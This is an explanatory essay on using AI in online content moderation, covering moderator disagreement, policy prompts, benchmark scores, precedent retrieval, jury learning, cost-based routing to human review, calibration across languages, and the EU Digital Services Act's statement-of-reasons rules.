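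Moderators of the same community often disagree. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 subreddits, most of them political or controversial. In about one case in seven, at least two moderators, human or bot, took opposite actions on the same content. Trolling and brigading (coordinated invasion by outsiders) were especially common among these disputes, probably because identifying them depends on judging what the user intended. Almost half of the disputes involved a bot. In 93% of those where a bot acted first and a person last, the bot had removed something that a person then approved. Many of those reversals may simply have corrected mistakes by crude word filters.

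However, the logs omit every case in which a second moderator would have disagreed but never looked. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which moderators reviewed old comments from large subreddits. The moderators disagreed with each other about 13% of the comments in one study and 23% in the other. Their judgments differed from what had happened to the comments 26% and 28% of the time.

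### What a majority label hides

Suppose 60% of a community's members call a joke acceptable and 40% do not. The usual way to train a classifier is to have several people label each post and keep the majority's answer. The joke then gets the same "acceptable" label as a sunset photo that nobody minds, so the classifier can't learn that members disagree about the joke.

Even that label depends partly on which members vote. If five are chosen at random, there is a 32% chance that most of them will call the joke unacceptable. And because a classifier has to give one answer, it can agree with at most 60% of the members about this joke.

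The label also doesn't show who objects. Suppose the community has 100 members, and 30 of them belong to the group the joke is about. If 27 of those 30 object, along with 13 of the other 70, the total is still 40%. The majority label is "acceptable" even though nine in ten members of the targeted group object.

Real ratings are often this divided. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people. When they reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, the raters disagreed 35.9% of the time. They also cite an estimate that a toxicity classifier's score drops from 0.95 against majority labels to 0.73 when the ratings of people outside the majority also count, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

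Members of a targeted group are sometimes stricter than outsiders about posts concerning their group, and sometimes more lenient. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared raters who belonged to the group a post was about with raters who did not. Outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than insiders to content about Asian people, but higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Lowering the threshold for removal for all content would therefore help some groups and silence others.

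### Giving a model the written rule

Many platforms and communities now skip the labelling and give a language model the rule itself. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, describe the approach, which works roughly like this:

1. Moderators or policy staff write the rule, usually with a description of what it covers.
2. Somebody turns it into a prompt, the text instructions that the model receives, and adds the permitted answers and perhaps some example posts.
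3. Software inserts the new post, sometimes with the discussion around it.
4. The model processes all of this text together and generates an answer, relying on patterns it learned in training. Software can restrict it to the permitted answers.
5. Software turns the answer into an action, such as removing the post or sending it to a person.

These steps don't check whether the model interprets "low-effort" as the moderators do. Palla and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, to apply different versions of the same policy to playlist requests from a music platform. Two versions that differed only in style and punctuation produced almost identical accuracy, 78.9% and 79.0%, but different answers for some requests. Average accuracy can't reveal this problem, and a change in the prompt's punctuation could determine whether a user's post is removed.

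The written rule also leaves out much of what moderators know. A gardening forum may ban advertising but let one member mention her seed shop because she answers everybody's questions. It may tolerate bad jokes on Fridays, or have decided after an argument three years ago that photos of wasp stings need a warning. A new volunteer learns these customs, exceptions and past rulings from the other moderators, but a model given only the rule text has no access to them. Some of this knowledge can be recovered from past decisions. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues extracted subreddits' unwritten criteria from past removals, as tables of expressions that tended to get a post removed.

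Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that prompts alone are a poor way to govern a community. Some of their objections are technical. The model's developer has usually given it instructions that take priority over the moderators' prompt, so a community's rule is only one instruction among several. Users can also write posts designed to trick the model.

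Better models may reduce those problems, but the objection about governance would remain. Volunteers who apply a rule themselves argue about borderline posts, notice how the community is changing and revise the rule. If a model takes over, they no longer learn from doing that work. They may reword rules to suit the model. They may also keep the prompt secret so that users can't get round it, but then members can't read the rule that actually applies to them. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist or supplement human decisions, because a model can't take responsibility for the decisions it makes.

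This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it has to be weighed against moderators' workload. Kachwala and colleagues cite an estimate that Reddit's volunteer moderators did more than $3.4 million worth of unpaid work in 2020. Some of them may happily give up a little deliberation to read fewer posts.

Reddit is already trying this approach on a large scale. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reported that over 700 communities had tested a tool in which language models judge whether a post matches the intent of a community's rule. According to Android Authority, moderators choose whether the tool flags suspected violations for review or removes them automatically. That choice matters a lot for the governance objection, because moderators who review flagged posts still see and argue about the borderline ones the tool catches,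 while those who use automatic removal may see only the ones whose posters complain.

### Scores on real community decisions

Kachwala and colleagues built their benchmark from comments in which Reddit moderators told users which rule they had broken. Each of its 13,371 items pairs a rule-breaking comment with one from the same discussion on which no moderator acted. The items cover 1,989 subreddits, 2,885 rules and nine languages. A model receives a comment, the subreddit's rules and varying amounts of context, and has to pick the broken rule or answer "none". A model that always answers "none" scores 50%.

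OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to reason at length and given the full context, scored 57.6%. It picked the right rule for 43% of the violations and cleared 73% of the compliant comments. The open-weight Qwen3-VL models scored between 45% and 52%. GPT-5.2 did best on rules that most communities share, scoring 69% on civility and 63% on self-promotion. On rules that need local judgment, it scored 47% for evidence, 44% for relevance and 43% for low effort, which is worse than answering "none" every time. Including the discussion, the original post and its images improved its overall score by less than three points.

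In one item from r/santamonica, a user arguing about a hotel redevelopment tells another "You must work for Dell" and then insults Dell. GPT-5.2 picked the rule about respecting other users. The moderators picked a more local rule against accusing people of being paid shills just because they disagree. The respect rule protects users of the subreddit, and the insult was about Dell, so the model also seems to have misapplied the rule as written.

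The benchmark has flaws that hold down any model's score. "Compliant" only means that no moderator acted, so some of those comments probably broke a rule without anyone noticing. The comments date from before March 2023, but the rules are from November 2025. GPT-5.2 is also no longer OpenAI's strongest model. Still, the result falls far short of what automatic removal would need. If 50 out of 1,000 comments broke a rule, GPT-5.2, performing as it did here, would name the right rule for about 21 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 260 of the other 950. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, since the benchmark takes its compliant comments from discussions where something had already gone wrong.

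### Judging from past cases

Courts make vague rules more definite by following earlier rulings, and a moderation system can use past cases in a similar way. Software converts each past case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar posts have similar numbers. When a new post arrives, the software finds the closest past cases and gives them to the model along with their outcomes.

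*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) measured how much this helps. It tested two models, Jev and Laya, which return a choice and a probability instead of free text. Each model judged posts with only the written rules, and then with the five most similar past decisions added. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model picked exactly the right rule or correctly found no violation.

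| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and past cases | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and past cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six large subreddits | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| PluRule test set | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Past cases helped Jev everywhere but made little difference to Laya on Reddit, so a community can't assume that its own model will benefit. Jev's gain was smaller on the full PluRule test, probably largely because more than half of the subreddits had no past cases to use. The cases had to come from the same subreddit in PluRule's training data, which covers only 861 of the 1,989 subreddits.

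*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, that judges posts directly from past cases. The system first summarises a post, keeping its most suspicious phrases word for word, then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. Each case that is similar enough to the new post votes for its own label, and the label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a person. When the policy changes, staff relabel the affected cases without retraining anything.

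Lu and colleagues tested the system on posts about hostility between men and women, using a dataset of 50,000 posts in which a policy change had altered 10,000 labels. Precision reached 86.8% and recall 90.1% in the best categories. The company reported these figures itself, and they measure agreement with its own labels.

Another option is to turn the cases back into rules. In *CHAIRO*, Mou and Wu (2026) trained a model to generate cases similar to a post, had a second model write a rule that fits them, and then retrained the first model with these rules included. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 89.2, compared with 84.7 when the rules came from single posts. Moderators can read an explicit rule and object to it. But the trained model generates its own comparison cases, so a "precedent" it relies on may not be a real case.

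### Choosing whose judgment to predict

Past cases record what moderators decided, which may differ from what members think. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, predicts the judgments of individual raters instead. The person running the system chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury by characteristics such as gender, race and politics. The software draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new comment and averages the predictions. It repeats this process 100 times and takes the median of the averages.

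In the example of the joke, if the jury mirrored the community, 40% of jurors would object on average, and the jury would clear the joke. If the targeted group held six of the 12 seats, 54% would object and the jury would remove the joke, even though nobody had changed their mind.

Jury learning predicted individual raters' toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 4, with an average error of 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. When the model was given only the raters' demographic groups, not their identities, its average error was 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. Gordon and colleagues also asked content moderators to design juries. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-White members as juries matching the dataset's makeup would have. Using these juries changed about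 14% of the decisions, mostly on comments that raters disagreed about more than usual.

Later work disagrees about how much demographics help. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which single traits such as age did not improve predictions, but finds that combinations do. The method in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) matched or beat jury learning in about half the training time, with the clearest gains on a safety dataset where raters often disagreed. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) also considers which group a comment targets, since the same rater may react differently to comments about different groups.

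Better predictions don't determine how the jury seats should be filled. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a paper on the human ratings used to train AI models, describes three roles for raters, including providing evidence of the right answer and having the authority to decide it. The paper places jury learning under authority. If that is right, whoever assigns the seats has to justify the choice to the community, and low prediction error doesn't justify it. Gordon and colleagues themselves warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its decisions.

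### New kinds of case and biased records

A hypothetical knitting forum has the rule "post your own work". Members start posting AI-generated pictures of jumpers that nobody has knitted, and the forum has never decided whether these count.

A model with only the written rule will probably give an answer anyway. The moderators could permit the answer "unclear", but the *RuleSafe-VL* results suggest that models are bad at identifying when it applies. Xiaohongshu's system sensibly sends unfamiliar posts to a person, but these pictures resemble thousands of jumpers that the forum has approved, so it would approve them based on those cases. Comparing posts with past cases can detect a new subject, but easily misses a new objection to a familiar one. A system that induces rules from those cases could produce one that allows pictures of finished jumpers. Jury learning would predict members' reactions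 from their ratings of other things. Gordon and colleagues tested it on comments it had not seen, but these came from the same dataset, so the test is weak evidence of how it would handle a new controversy. Asking a dozen real members would be better and wouldn't take long.

Suppose the forum's earlier moderators disliked posts in a regional dialect and removed 60% of them as low-effort. If the 16 closest cases are all dialect posts with that removal rate, and each counts as an independent draw, the vote will favor removal 72% of the time and tie another 14%. A majority vote can therefore make a biased record worse. Mazzoni and Failla warn that precedents may reproduce past bias, and that knowing where each one came from reveals the bias but doesn't remove it. But once someone notices the bias, a library of cases is easy to correct, because staff can relabel the bad ones.

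An induced rule might require standard spelling in posts, which sounds neutral. Members could read the rule and reject it, but Mou and Wu's system uses its rules in training, so removing one would require retraining the model. A model given only the written rule does not learn from the forum's record but keeps any bias it learned elsewhere. A jury's decisions depend on its raters, and *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* notes that people with negative beliefs about a group are less likely to label attacks on it as hateful. Giving dialect speakers more seats on the jury would help if the dataset includes enough of them.

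### Platform rules and community norms

Meta has one rulebook for billions of people, so when two reviewers reach different decisions on the same post, at least one of them is wrong by the company's standards. When two subreddits treat the same post differently, both may be doing what their members want. Volunteer moderators write their community's rules, apply them and change them when they stop working, often after talking to each other and sometimes to the members.

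Reddit communities set their own rules, but they must also follow Reddit's site-wide content policy, which its staff enforce. Communities that repeatedly break it risk a ban. An AI system that moderates a subreddit therefore has to follow local custom only within those limits. On Mastodon, a network of separately run servers, each server sets its own rules. *Federating Governance* (2026) examined 1,100 of these rules and found that 85% fitted an existing list of rule types. Communities may therefore differ less in the subjects of their rules than in how they interpret them, and a prompt that lists the rules leaves out those interpretations.

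Moderators of a small forum, like those of large platforms, should keep removed posts and recheck some that nobody contested. The moderator who rechecks a post should decide before seeing the first moderator's decision. The panel system that Koshy and colleagues designed does this by hiding earlier votes from each moderator until they have voted.

Other lessons don't transfer. A forum that removes 20 posts a month can't audit 1,000 of them, and no outside body is likely to publish reasoned rulings on its customs. Its moderators also can't treat their own reading of a rule as the right answer, the way Meta's auditors do, because members may reasonably think the moderators have misunderstood the community. But unlike Meta, the forum can ask its members directly and change a rule the same week, and people who lose the argument can leave and start another forum.

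Shared AI tools could reduce this advantage. When a volunteer misreads a rule, the mistake affects one community. Reddit has more than 100,000 communities, and if the same model interprets the rules in most of them, it can make the same mistake in all of those at once. Each team of moderators would see only a few examples and might assume they were random errors, so Reddit itself would have to look for the pattern.

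## Deciding which cases go to a human

An automated system can remove a post, leave it up or pass it to a person. Removing it or leaving it up risks a mistake, while passing it on takes a reviewer's time. The sensible choice is the one with the lowest expected loss, which is the harm from each possible mistake multiplied by its probability.

### The three expected losses

Let p be the probability that the post breaks a rule.

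- Automatic removal has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the cost of a wrongful removal.
- Leaving the post up has an expected loss of p times the cost of a missed violation.
- Human review costs the reviewer's time, plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes.

Suppose a review counts as a loss of 1, a missed violation or a wrongful removal counts as a loss of 10, and the reviewer is never wrong. Let p be the probability that a post violates the rules. At p = 0.5, either automatic action has an expected loss of 5, so review is better. At p = 0.05, leaving the post up has an expected loss of 0.5, so review isn't worth it. The break-even points are p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, and a person should review any post between them.

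Now suppose the action is an account ban, and a mistaken ban counts as a loss of 200 because the user may lose years of photos or a source of income. An automatic ban is better than review only if 200 × (1 − p) is less than 1, so p must be above 0.995. The lower end of the band stays at 0.1. At p = 0.95, the system may therefore remove a post by itself but should ask a person before banning anyone.

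Real reviewers make mistakes. If they misjudge 10% of violations and 10% of innocent cases, the expected loss from reviewing a post rises from 1 to 2, and the band for posts shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.8. The band for bans shrinks much more, to between about 0.72 and 0.99. Below 0.72, a reviewer who wrongly bans one innocent user in ten does more harm than the violations would, so the system should leave the account alone. This is a good reason to send possible bans to specialists.

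The costs used to decide which cases go to a human are value judgments, and the results depend heavily on who makes them. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of a mistake from the business a platform would lose when users left. By its estimates, a human review costs about 64% as much as a mistake, so a review is worthwhile only when the AI is more likely to be wrong than right. A user who has lost an account would probably assign a different cost to a mistake.

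### Calibration

The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often posts with that score break a community rule. Nine in ten of the posts scored at 0.9, for example, should break one. Overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence because it keeps cases away from the people who could correct the system's mistakes.

In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) audited a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, using 142,658 online comments that several people had rated. Where the model gave a 0.97 probability that a comment was toxic, on average only 49% of the raters had called it toxic. With the loss values for a post, a system using the model's probability calculates an expected loss of 0.3 for automatic removal and removes the post. If the true probability is 49%, the expected loss is 5.1, five times the loss from asking a person.

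Temperature scaling is a crude correction for overconfidence, but it works surprisingly well. It converts the model's probability into log-odds, divides by a constant chosen on a labelled sample, and converts the result back. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose open models on about 1,400 moderation items and found them all overconfident. The best constants ranged from 2.7, which lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.85, to 9.0, which lowers it to 0.62. Either result would move the post from automatic removal into the band for human review. The correction cut calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

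Temperature scaling can't change how a model ranks its cases by confidence, though. If the model is at least as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, reviewing its least confident decisions won't find many mistakes. Hu calculated the error rate left after people reviewed the least confident half of each model's decisions. It fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo-2-7B, even though OLMo was the best calibrated of the five models in the main ranking.

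These models are small and old. Yadav also tested 14 much stronger ones, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and measured calibration errors between 5% and 19%. That comparison used only 56 comments, too few to say which model is best, but it suggests that a platform can't assume a strong model is well calibrated.

### Confident mistakes about dialects and languages

A system can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for a small group. Suppose 2% of the posts that a system scores at 0.95 are in a particular dialect, and the system is correct on half of those and about 95.9% of the others. Its average accuracy is 95%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. Yet it automatically removes the dialect posts, half of them wrongly, and reviewers don't see these mistakes unless users appeal.

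A confidence threshold chosen for English may also work less well in other languages. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 open models that return a probability for each possible answer, using 14 languages and tasks that included content safety. Outside English, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points, but confidence fell by only 1.8. A threshold that kept automatic decisions 95% accurate in English kept them only 90% accurate in Tamil, doubling the error rate. The largest mismatch was on safety questions in Swahili, where confidence fell 11.6 points less than accuracy did.

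One cause may be how developers train chatbots. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that tuning models on examples in widely used languages could make them much more confident in rarer languages with little or no gain in accuracy.

A platform can set a separate threshold for each language. Du and colleagues found that 200 labelled items per language were enough to bring accuracy back to 94.7% on average. But a threshold strict enough for 95% accuracy in Tamil would send 40% of Tamil items to human reviewers, compared with 15% in English, and the platform may well have few reviewers who read Tamil.

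Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, studied correct answers that a confidence threshold sends to people unnecessarily. They gave three commercial systems 1,000 requests to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages, and applied a threshold of 0.9. Even when a system had understood a request in both English and another language, the English version cleared the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna handled 59% of the English requests automatically but only 27% of the Javanese ones. A similar gap in moderation would mean that Javanese speakers waited for a person more often even when the software had judged their posts correctly. Translating the requests into English almost closed the gap at that threshold, but this fix is risky for moderation because a translation can easily lose the tone that separates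 a joke from an insult.

### Disagreement and learning to defer

A confidence score near 0.5 can mean that the model lacks information or that the case is contested. These situations need different responses, but the score alone doesn't distinguish them.

Confidence may not detect contested cases at all. Yadav tested whether the model was less sure about the comments that divided the raters most. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing, its confidence scored 0.46. Yadav then asked the model six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it was a threat, an insult or an attack on someone's identity, and measured how undecided the answers were. This measure scored 0.75. But it scored 0.52 on hate speech from another platform, so the questions have to match what people there disagree about.

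Sending contested comments to people did not save money, either. Yadav set the cost of a missed violation at 5, a wrongful removal at 1 and a review at 0.5. With those costs, review is the least expensive option when the probability of a violation is between 0.1 and 0.5. A comment that splits the raters evenly has a probability of 0.5, at which automatic removal costs the same as review. Choosing cases by the six questions reduced costs hardly more than choosing them at random. A platform that wants people to settle contested cases therefore needs a separate route for them, or has to add to the formula a cost for deciding them without a person.

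Another way to find contested cases is to look for disagreement among several AI reviewers. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave one model five sets of instructions, each stressing a different concern, such as harm prevention, free expression or community norms. The five versions judged 1,000 comments, and fewer than four of the five agreed on 762 of them. Sending every disagreement to a person would therefore have left people to review at least three-quarters of the comments.

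Wawer and Chudziak therefore also compared the AI reviewers' explanations. Human raters disagreed most about the 127 comments on which the AI reviewers gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts. The combined signal identified the most divisive comments with an F1 score of 0.59 out of 1, compared with 0.47 for a single model's stated confidence. This is an improvement, but the detector is still rather poor. The advantage disappeared when all five reviewers had the same instructions.

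A more direct approach, learning to defer, trains a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work at the moderation vendor Zefr, trained such a model on the first model's probabilities and stated confidence. They also gave the first model two more possible answers, one for inconclusive evidence and one for inconclusive policy. This helps route cases, because a senior reviewer can look for missing evidence, but filling a gap in the policy takes someone with authority over the rules.

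In a test with GPT-4o-mini on English texts, the first model made 150 mistakes. The published scores imply that the second model caught about 105 of them with 148 reviews. The best simple confidence score caught about 117 but required 331 reviews. On a harder set of videos in 12 languages, the method helped with some models but not others.

The paper reports that the second model cut costs by 71% compared with the simple score, but its formula deducts each caught mistake twice. If each is deducted only once, at the paper's own prices, the second model costs about 7% less than trusting the AI every time, and the simple score costs much more than trusting the AI. The second model's saving is small mostly because review is expensive. If a mistake cost ten times as much as a review, as in the first example, both methods would cut costs by more than half.

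### How abstention can widen gaps

When a system passes its uncertain cases to people, the accuracy of its remaining decisions normally rises. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that the improvement can go mainly to groups the system already judged well. They trained models on five datasets and let them abstain on increasing numbers of cases. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

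On a dataset of 448,000 comments labelled for toxicity, letting models abstain more often sometimes slightly raised accuracy for the worst-served group and sometimes lowered it. Jones and colleagues traced the problem to confident mistakes, which were unusually common in the groups that fared worst. For example, suppose a system misjudges 300 of 1,000 posts in a dialect, and 200 of those mistakes are among the 500 posts it is confident about. If it sends the other 500 posts to people, the error rate among its automatic decisions rises from 30% to 40%.

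Dialect speakers are still better off overall if the reviewers are good, because total mistakes fall from 300 to about 200. But the system makes few confident mistakes about speakers of the standard language, so nearly all the mistakes about them might disappear. Jones and colleagues got better results from models trained to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention. Abstention then helped every group. This training requires data on who belongs to each group, and platforms often lack it.

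Sending a case to a human can disadvantage the person it concerns. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) used decisions about credit and reoffending to analyse how British discrimination law applies when a system leaves uncertain cases to a human. People from groups with little training data get uncertain predictions more often, so they wait longer and depend more on the judgment of an individual official. The researchers think it is legally safer to show the official the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain, but they admit that nobody knows whether this leads to better decisions. In moderation, the wait matters most for posts about current events, which may be worthless by the time a reviewer approves them.

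### Triggers that ignore confidence

No threshold can catch a mistake that the system is sure about. Some cases should therefore go to a person whatever their score.

The severity of the penalty is the easiest trigger for human review to justify, because of the harm a mistaken ban does. A platform has to consider all the consequences of a decision, including strikes. The Oversight Board warned in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) that automated violations can accumulate fast enough to disable an account. If one more strike would close the account, the system should treat the next removal as a ban and send it to a person first. Meta has committed to keeping people involved in appeals over disabled accounts, but that review happens after the user has lost the account.

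Another reason to send a case to a human is a plausible exception to the rule, such as news, satire or education. In one of the Board's first cases, a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them showing uncovered nipples, and a nudity classifier removed it. Meta's rules allowed nudity for this purpose, and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image.

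The Board told Meta to get better at detecting text in images. In July 2021, Meta introduced changes that improved how Instagram recognised signals of a breast cancer context, including text. In 30 days in February and March 2023, the changes helped send 2,500 more posts to human review that Meta would previously have removed. The figure doesn't show how many of those posts reviewers kept up, so it isn't a count of corrected mistakes. Still, this is a good example of a modest technical change that works, because the software only had to detect words that made an exception plausible and a person could then decide whether the picture was medical. People will abuse such a trigger by adding "breast cancer" to pornography, but that will only send their posts to a reviewer.

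Platforms should also send more cases to people during a crisis, though they are tempted to send fewer. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove content from Israel and Gaza under several rules. The Oversight Board found that this removed a lot of harmless content. For example, software removed a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and then rejected the user's appeal, without human review of either decision.

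The rule explains what went wrong. Suppose a crisis raises the harm of a missed violation from 10 to 100, while the harm of a wrongful removal stays at 10. The lower end of the review band drops from 0.1 to 0.01, but the threshold for automatic removal stays at 0.9, so the crisis justifies more review but not more automatic removals. If no reviewers are available, the platform has to either remove each post or leave it up, and the break-even point is a 0.09 probability of violation. It therefore removes posts that are probably harmless. An emergency plan should include extra reviewers who know the region and its languages.

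People should review more posts in any language where the system has tested badly, even if its confidence scores are high, until its test results improve. The test has to use material that people wrote or translated. Du and colleagues found that models did 15.3 points worse in Tamil than in English on a reading test translated by people, but only 6.2 points worse when a language model had translated it. Posts that mix languages need a separate check. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) proposes comparing the system's decisions on two versions of a post, one in plain English and one that mixes languages, and sending the post to a person if the decisions differ.

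New patterns are the hardest to catch. Anti-vaccine groups on Facebook have called themselves "dinner parties", and a classifier that wasn't trained on the code will let them through with high confidence. A sudden rise in user reports about an innocent-looking phrase is therefore a better trigger for human review than the classifier's confidence score. So is a small random sample of high-confidence decisions, which can reveal mistakes nobody suspected. According to RTÉ, Meta considers AI better suited to areas where offenders keep changing tactics, such as drug sales and scams. That is reasonable once a few early human decisions have established what the new tactic is, because software can then handle the thousands of copies.

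### When there are too few reviewers

If these triggers together produce more cases than the reviewers can handle, the platform should rank cases by the net loss a review would prevent, which is the expected loss of the better automatic action minus the cost of the review. The examples below assume perfect reviewers and a review cost of 1.

| Case | p | Cost of missed violation | Cost of wrongful action | Loss without review | Saved by review |
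| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account ban | 0.95 | 10 | 200 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Post spreading fast | 0.20 | 100 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Ordinary post | 0.50 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Ordinary post | 0.85 | 10 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Ranking the queue by savings puts the ban first, while ranking it by uncertainty would put the ordinary post with p = 0.5 first and the ban last. If some cases take longer than others, the platform should rank them by the saving divided by the time needed.

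When reviewers are scarce, a case has to benefit more from review to be worth sending to them. If each review has to save at least 2, the band for ordinary posts shrinks from 0.1–0.9 to 0.3–0.7. The band for bans shrinks only to 0.3–0.985, so bans keep most of their protection.

According to the Oversight Board, the factors Meta's classifiers score include the probability of a violation, its severity and how fast the content is spreading. All three concern the harm of leaving a post up. If the queue were ranked only by these factors, reviewers would see dangerous posts quickly, but a journalist facing a mistaken ban would get no priority.

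The shortage of reviewers also varies widely by language. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a queue of tweets ranked by predicted hatefulness and early engagement. In German, about 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent most of the preventable exposure to hate. Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result, partly because it had more content and partly because the software was worse at detecting hate in it. Because poor detection increases the need for reviewers, allocating them by number of users would leave Arabic speakers with worse protection.

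### If the model is better than the reviewer

Sending cases to people makes sense only if people judge them better than the model does. In Meta's tests, its new models already beat its review teams on some tasks, such as finding adult sexual solicitation. If an outsourced reviewer is wrong 10% of the time and the model 5%, letting the reviewer overrule the model doubles the number of mistakes.

There are strong reasons not to send clear violations to human review routinely. One is the psychological toll on moderators, which *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) notes. If software can recognise another copy of a known beheading video, there is no reason to make someone watch it.

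But comparing averages doesn't settle who should decide the cases that are difficult for the model. Suppose the model gives a post a p of 0.7, so automatic removal would be wrong 30% of the time. For an ordinary post, removal then has an expected loss of 3. A reviewer who gets 15% of such cases wrong reduces the loss to 2.5, including the cost of the review, even if that reviewer is worse than the model on average. Meta could test this by publishing the model's and the reviewers' error rates for escalated cases only, broken down by rule and language.

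Platforms also choose the quality of their human review. Practitioners interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that companies outsource moderation to regions with lower labour costs, and that machine learning is reliable only for content on which people broadly agree. An AI system that outperforms a hurried reviewer who doesn't know the local slang may still do worse than a specialist who does. A platform that automates the easy cases can spend some of the savings on fewer, better reviewers.

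Those reviewers could still use AI. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes models deciding easy cases and preparing reasons for the people who decide hard ones. That saves time, but a reviewer who mostly agrees with the model adds delay and very little protection. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that people accept a model's recommendation more readily when it comes with an explanation, whether or not the recommendation is right.

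In a contested case, a more accurate model may not help until someone with authority decides what the rule covers. A platform also needs human decisions to check whether a model that reports 95% confidence is right about 95% of the time.

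## Giving reasons for a decision

Whether a person or software removes a post, a notice that says only "You violated our Community Standards" is too vague to help the post's author, researchers or regulators. An author who wants to follow the rule next time needs to know which rule the post broke and which part broke it. An author who thinks the decision was wrong also needs to know what facts the platform relied on, any exception it considered and how to appeal. Researchers and regulators need reasons in a comparable form across millions of decisions to check whether a platform treats similar posts alike.

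### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies when a platform restricts something because it is illegal or breaks the platform's own terms. Restrictions include removing or demoting a post, stopping payments, and suspending or closing an account. The statement of reasons must cover:

- the restriction and, where relevant, the territory it applies to and how long it lasts;
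- the facts and circumstances behind the decision, such as whether it followed a user's report or the platform's own investigation;
- any use of automation, both in finding the content and in deciding what to do with it;
- the law or contract term the platform relied on, and why the content falls under it;
- the ways to seek redress, including the internal complaints system, out-of-court bodies and the courts.

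The platform has to name the person who reported the content only where this is strictly necessary. Someone accused of infringing a copyright, for example, can hardly defend themselves without knowing who claims to own it. Platforms don't have to give a statement of reasons for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, or to users whose contact details they don't have.

The statement must be "clear and easily comprehensible and as precise and specific as reasonably possible". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that nobody has defined how specific that is, so platforms largely decide for themselves.

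Software may write the statement. The platform must disclose its use of automation, but Article 17 doesn't list the system's confidence or its interpretation of the post among what the platform must tell the user.

### Two notices for the same post

Suppose a woman posts: "A man on my bus called my neighbour a ___ this morning. Nobody should have to hear that word on the way to work." Where the blank is, she writes out an ethnic slur. The platform bans ethnic slurs but lets people quote one in order to condemn it. Its software removes her post anyway. A poor notice might read:

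> Your post goes against our Community Standards on hateful conduct, so we removed it. We use a combination of technology and human review to keep our community safe.

She can't tell from this whether the platform objects to the word itself or thinks she was insulting her neighbour. The second sentence describes the company's general practice, so she doesn't know whether anybody has looked at her post. She also doesn't learn about the penalty or how to appeal. A good notice would be longer:

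> We removed your post of 3 December, and other people can no longer see it. The word "___" in your first sentence breaks Rule 4.2, which bans slurs for ethnic groups. You may quote a slur in order to condemn it, but we decided that this exception does not apply because we found no criticism of the word in your post. Software found and removed the post, and no person has looked at it. You now have one strike, which expires in 90 days. Three strikes would suspend your account for a week. If you think we are wrong, you can press "Appeal" within six months and tell us what we missed. A member of staff will then review the post. You can also take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body or to court.

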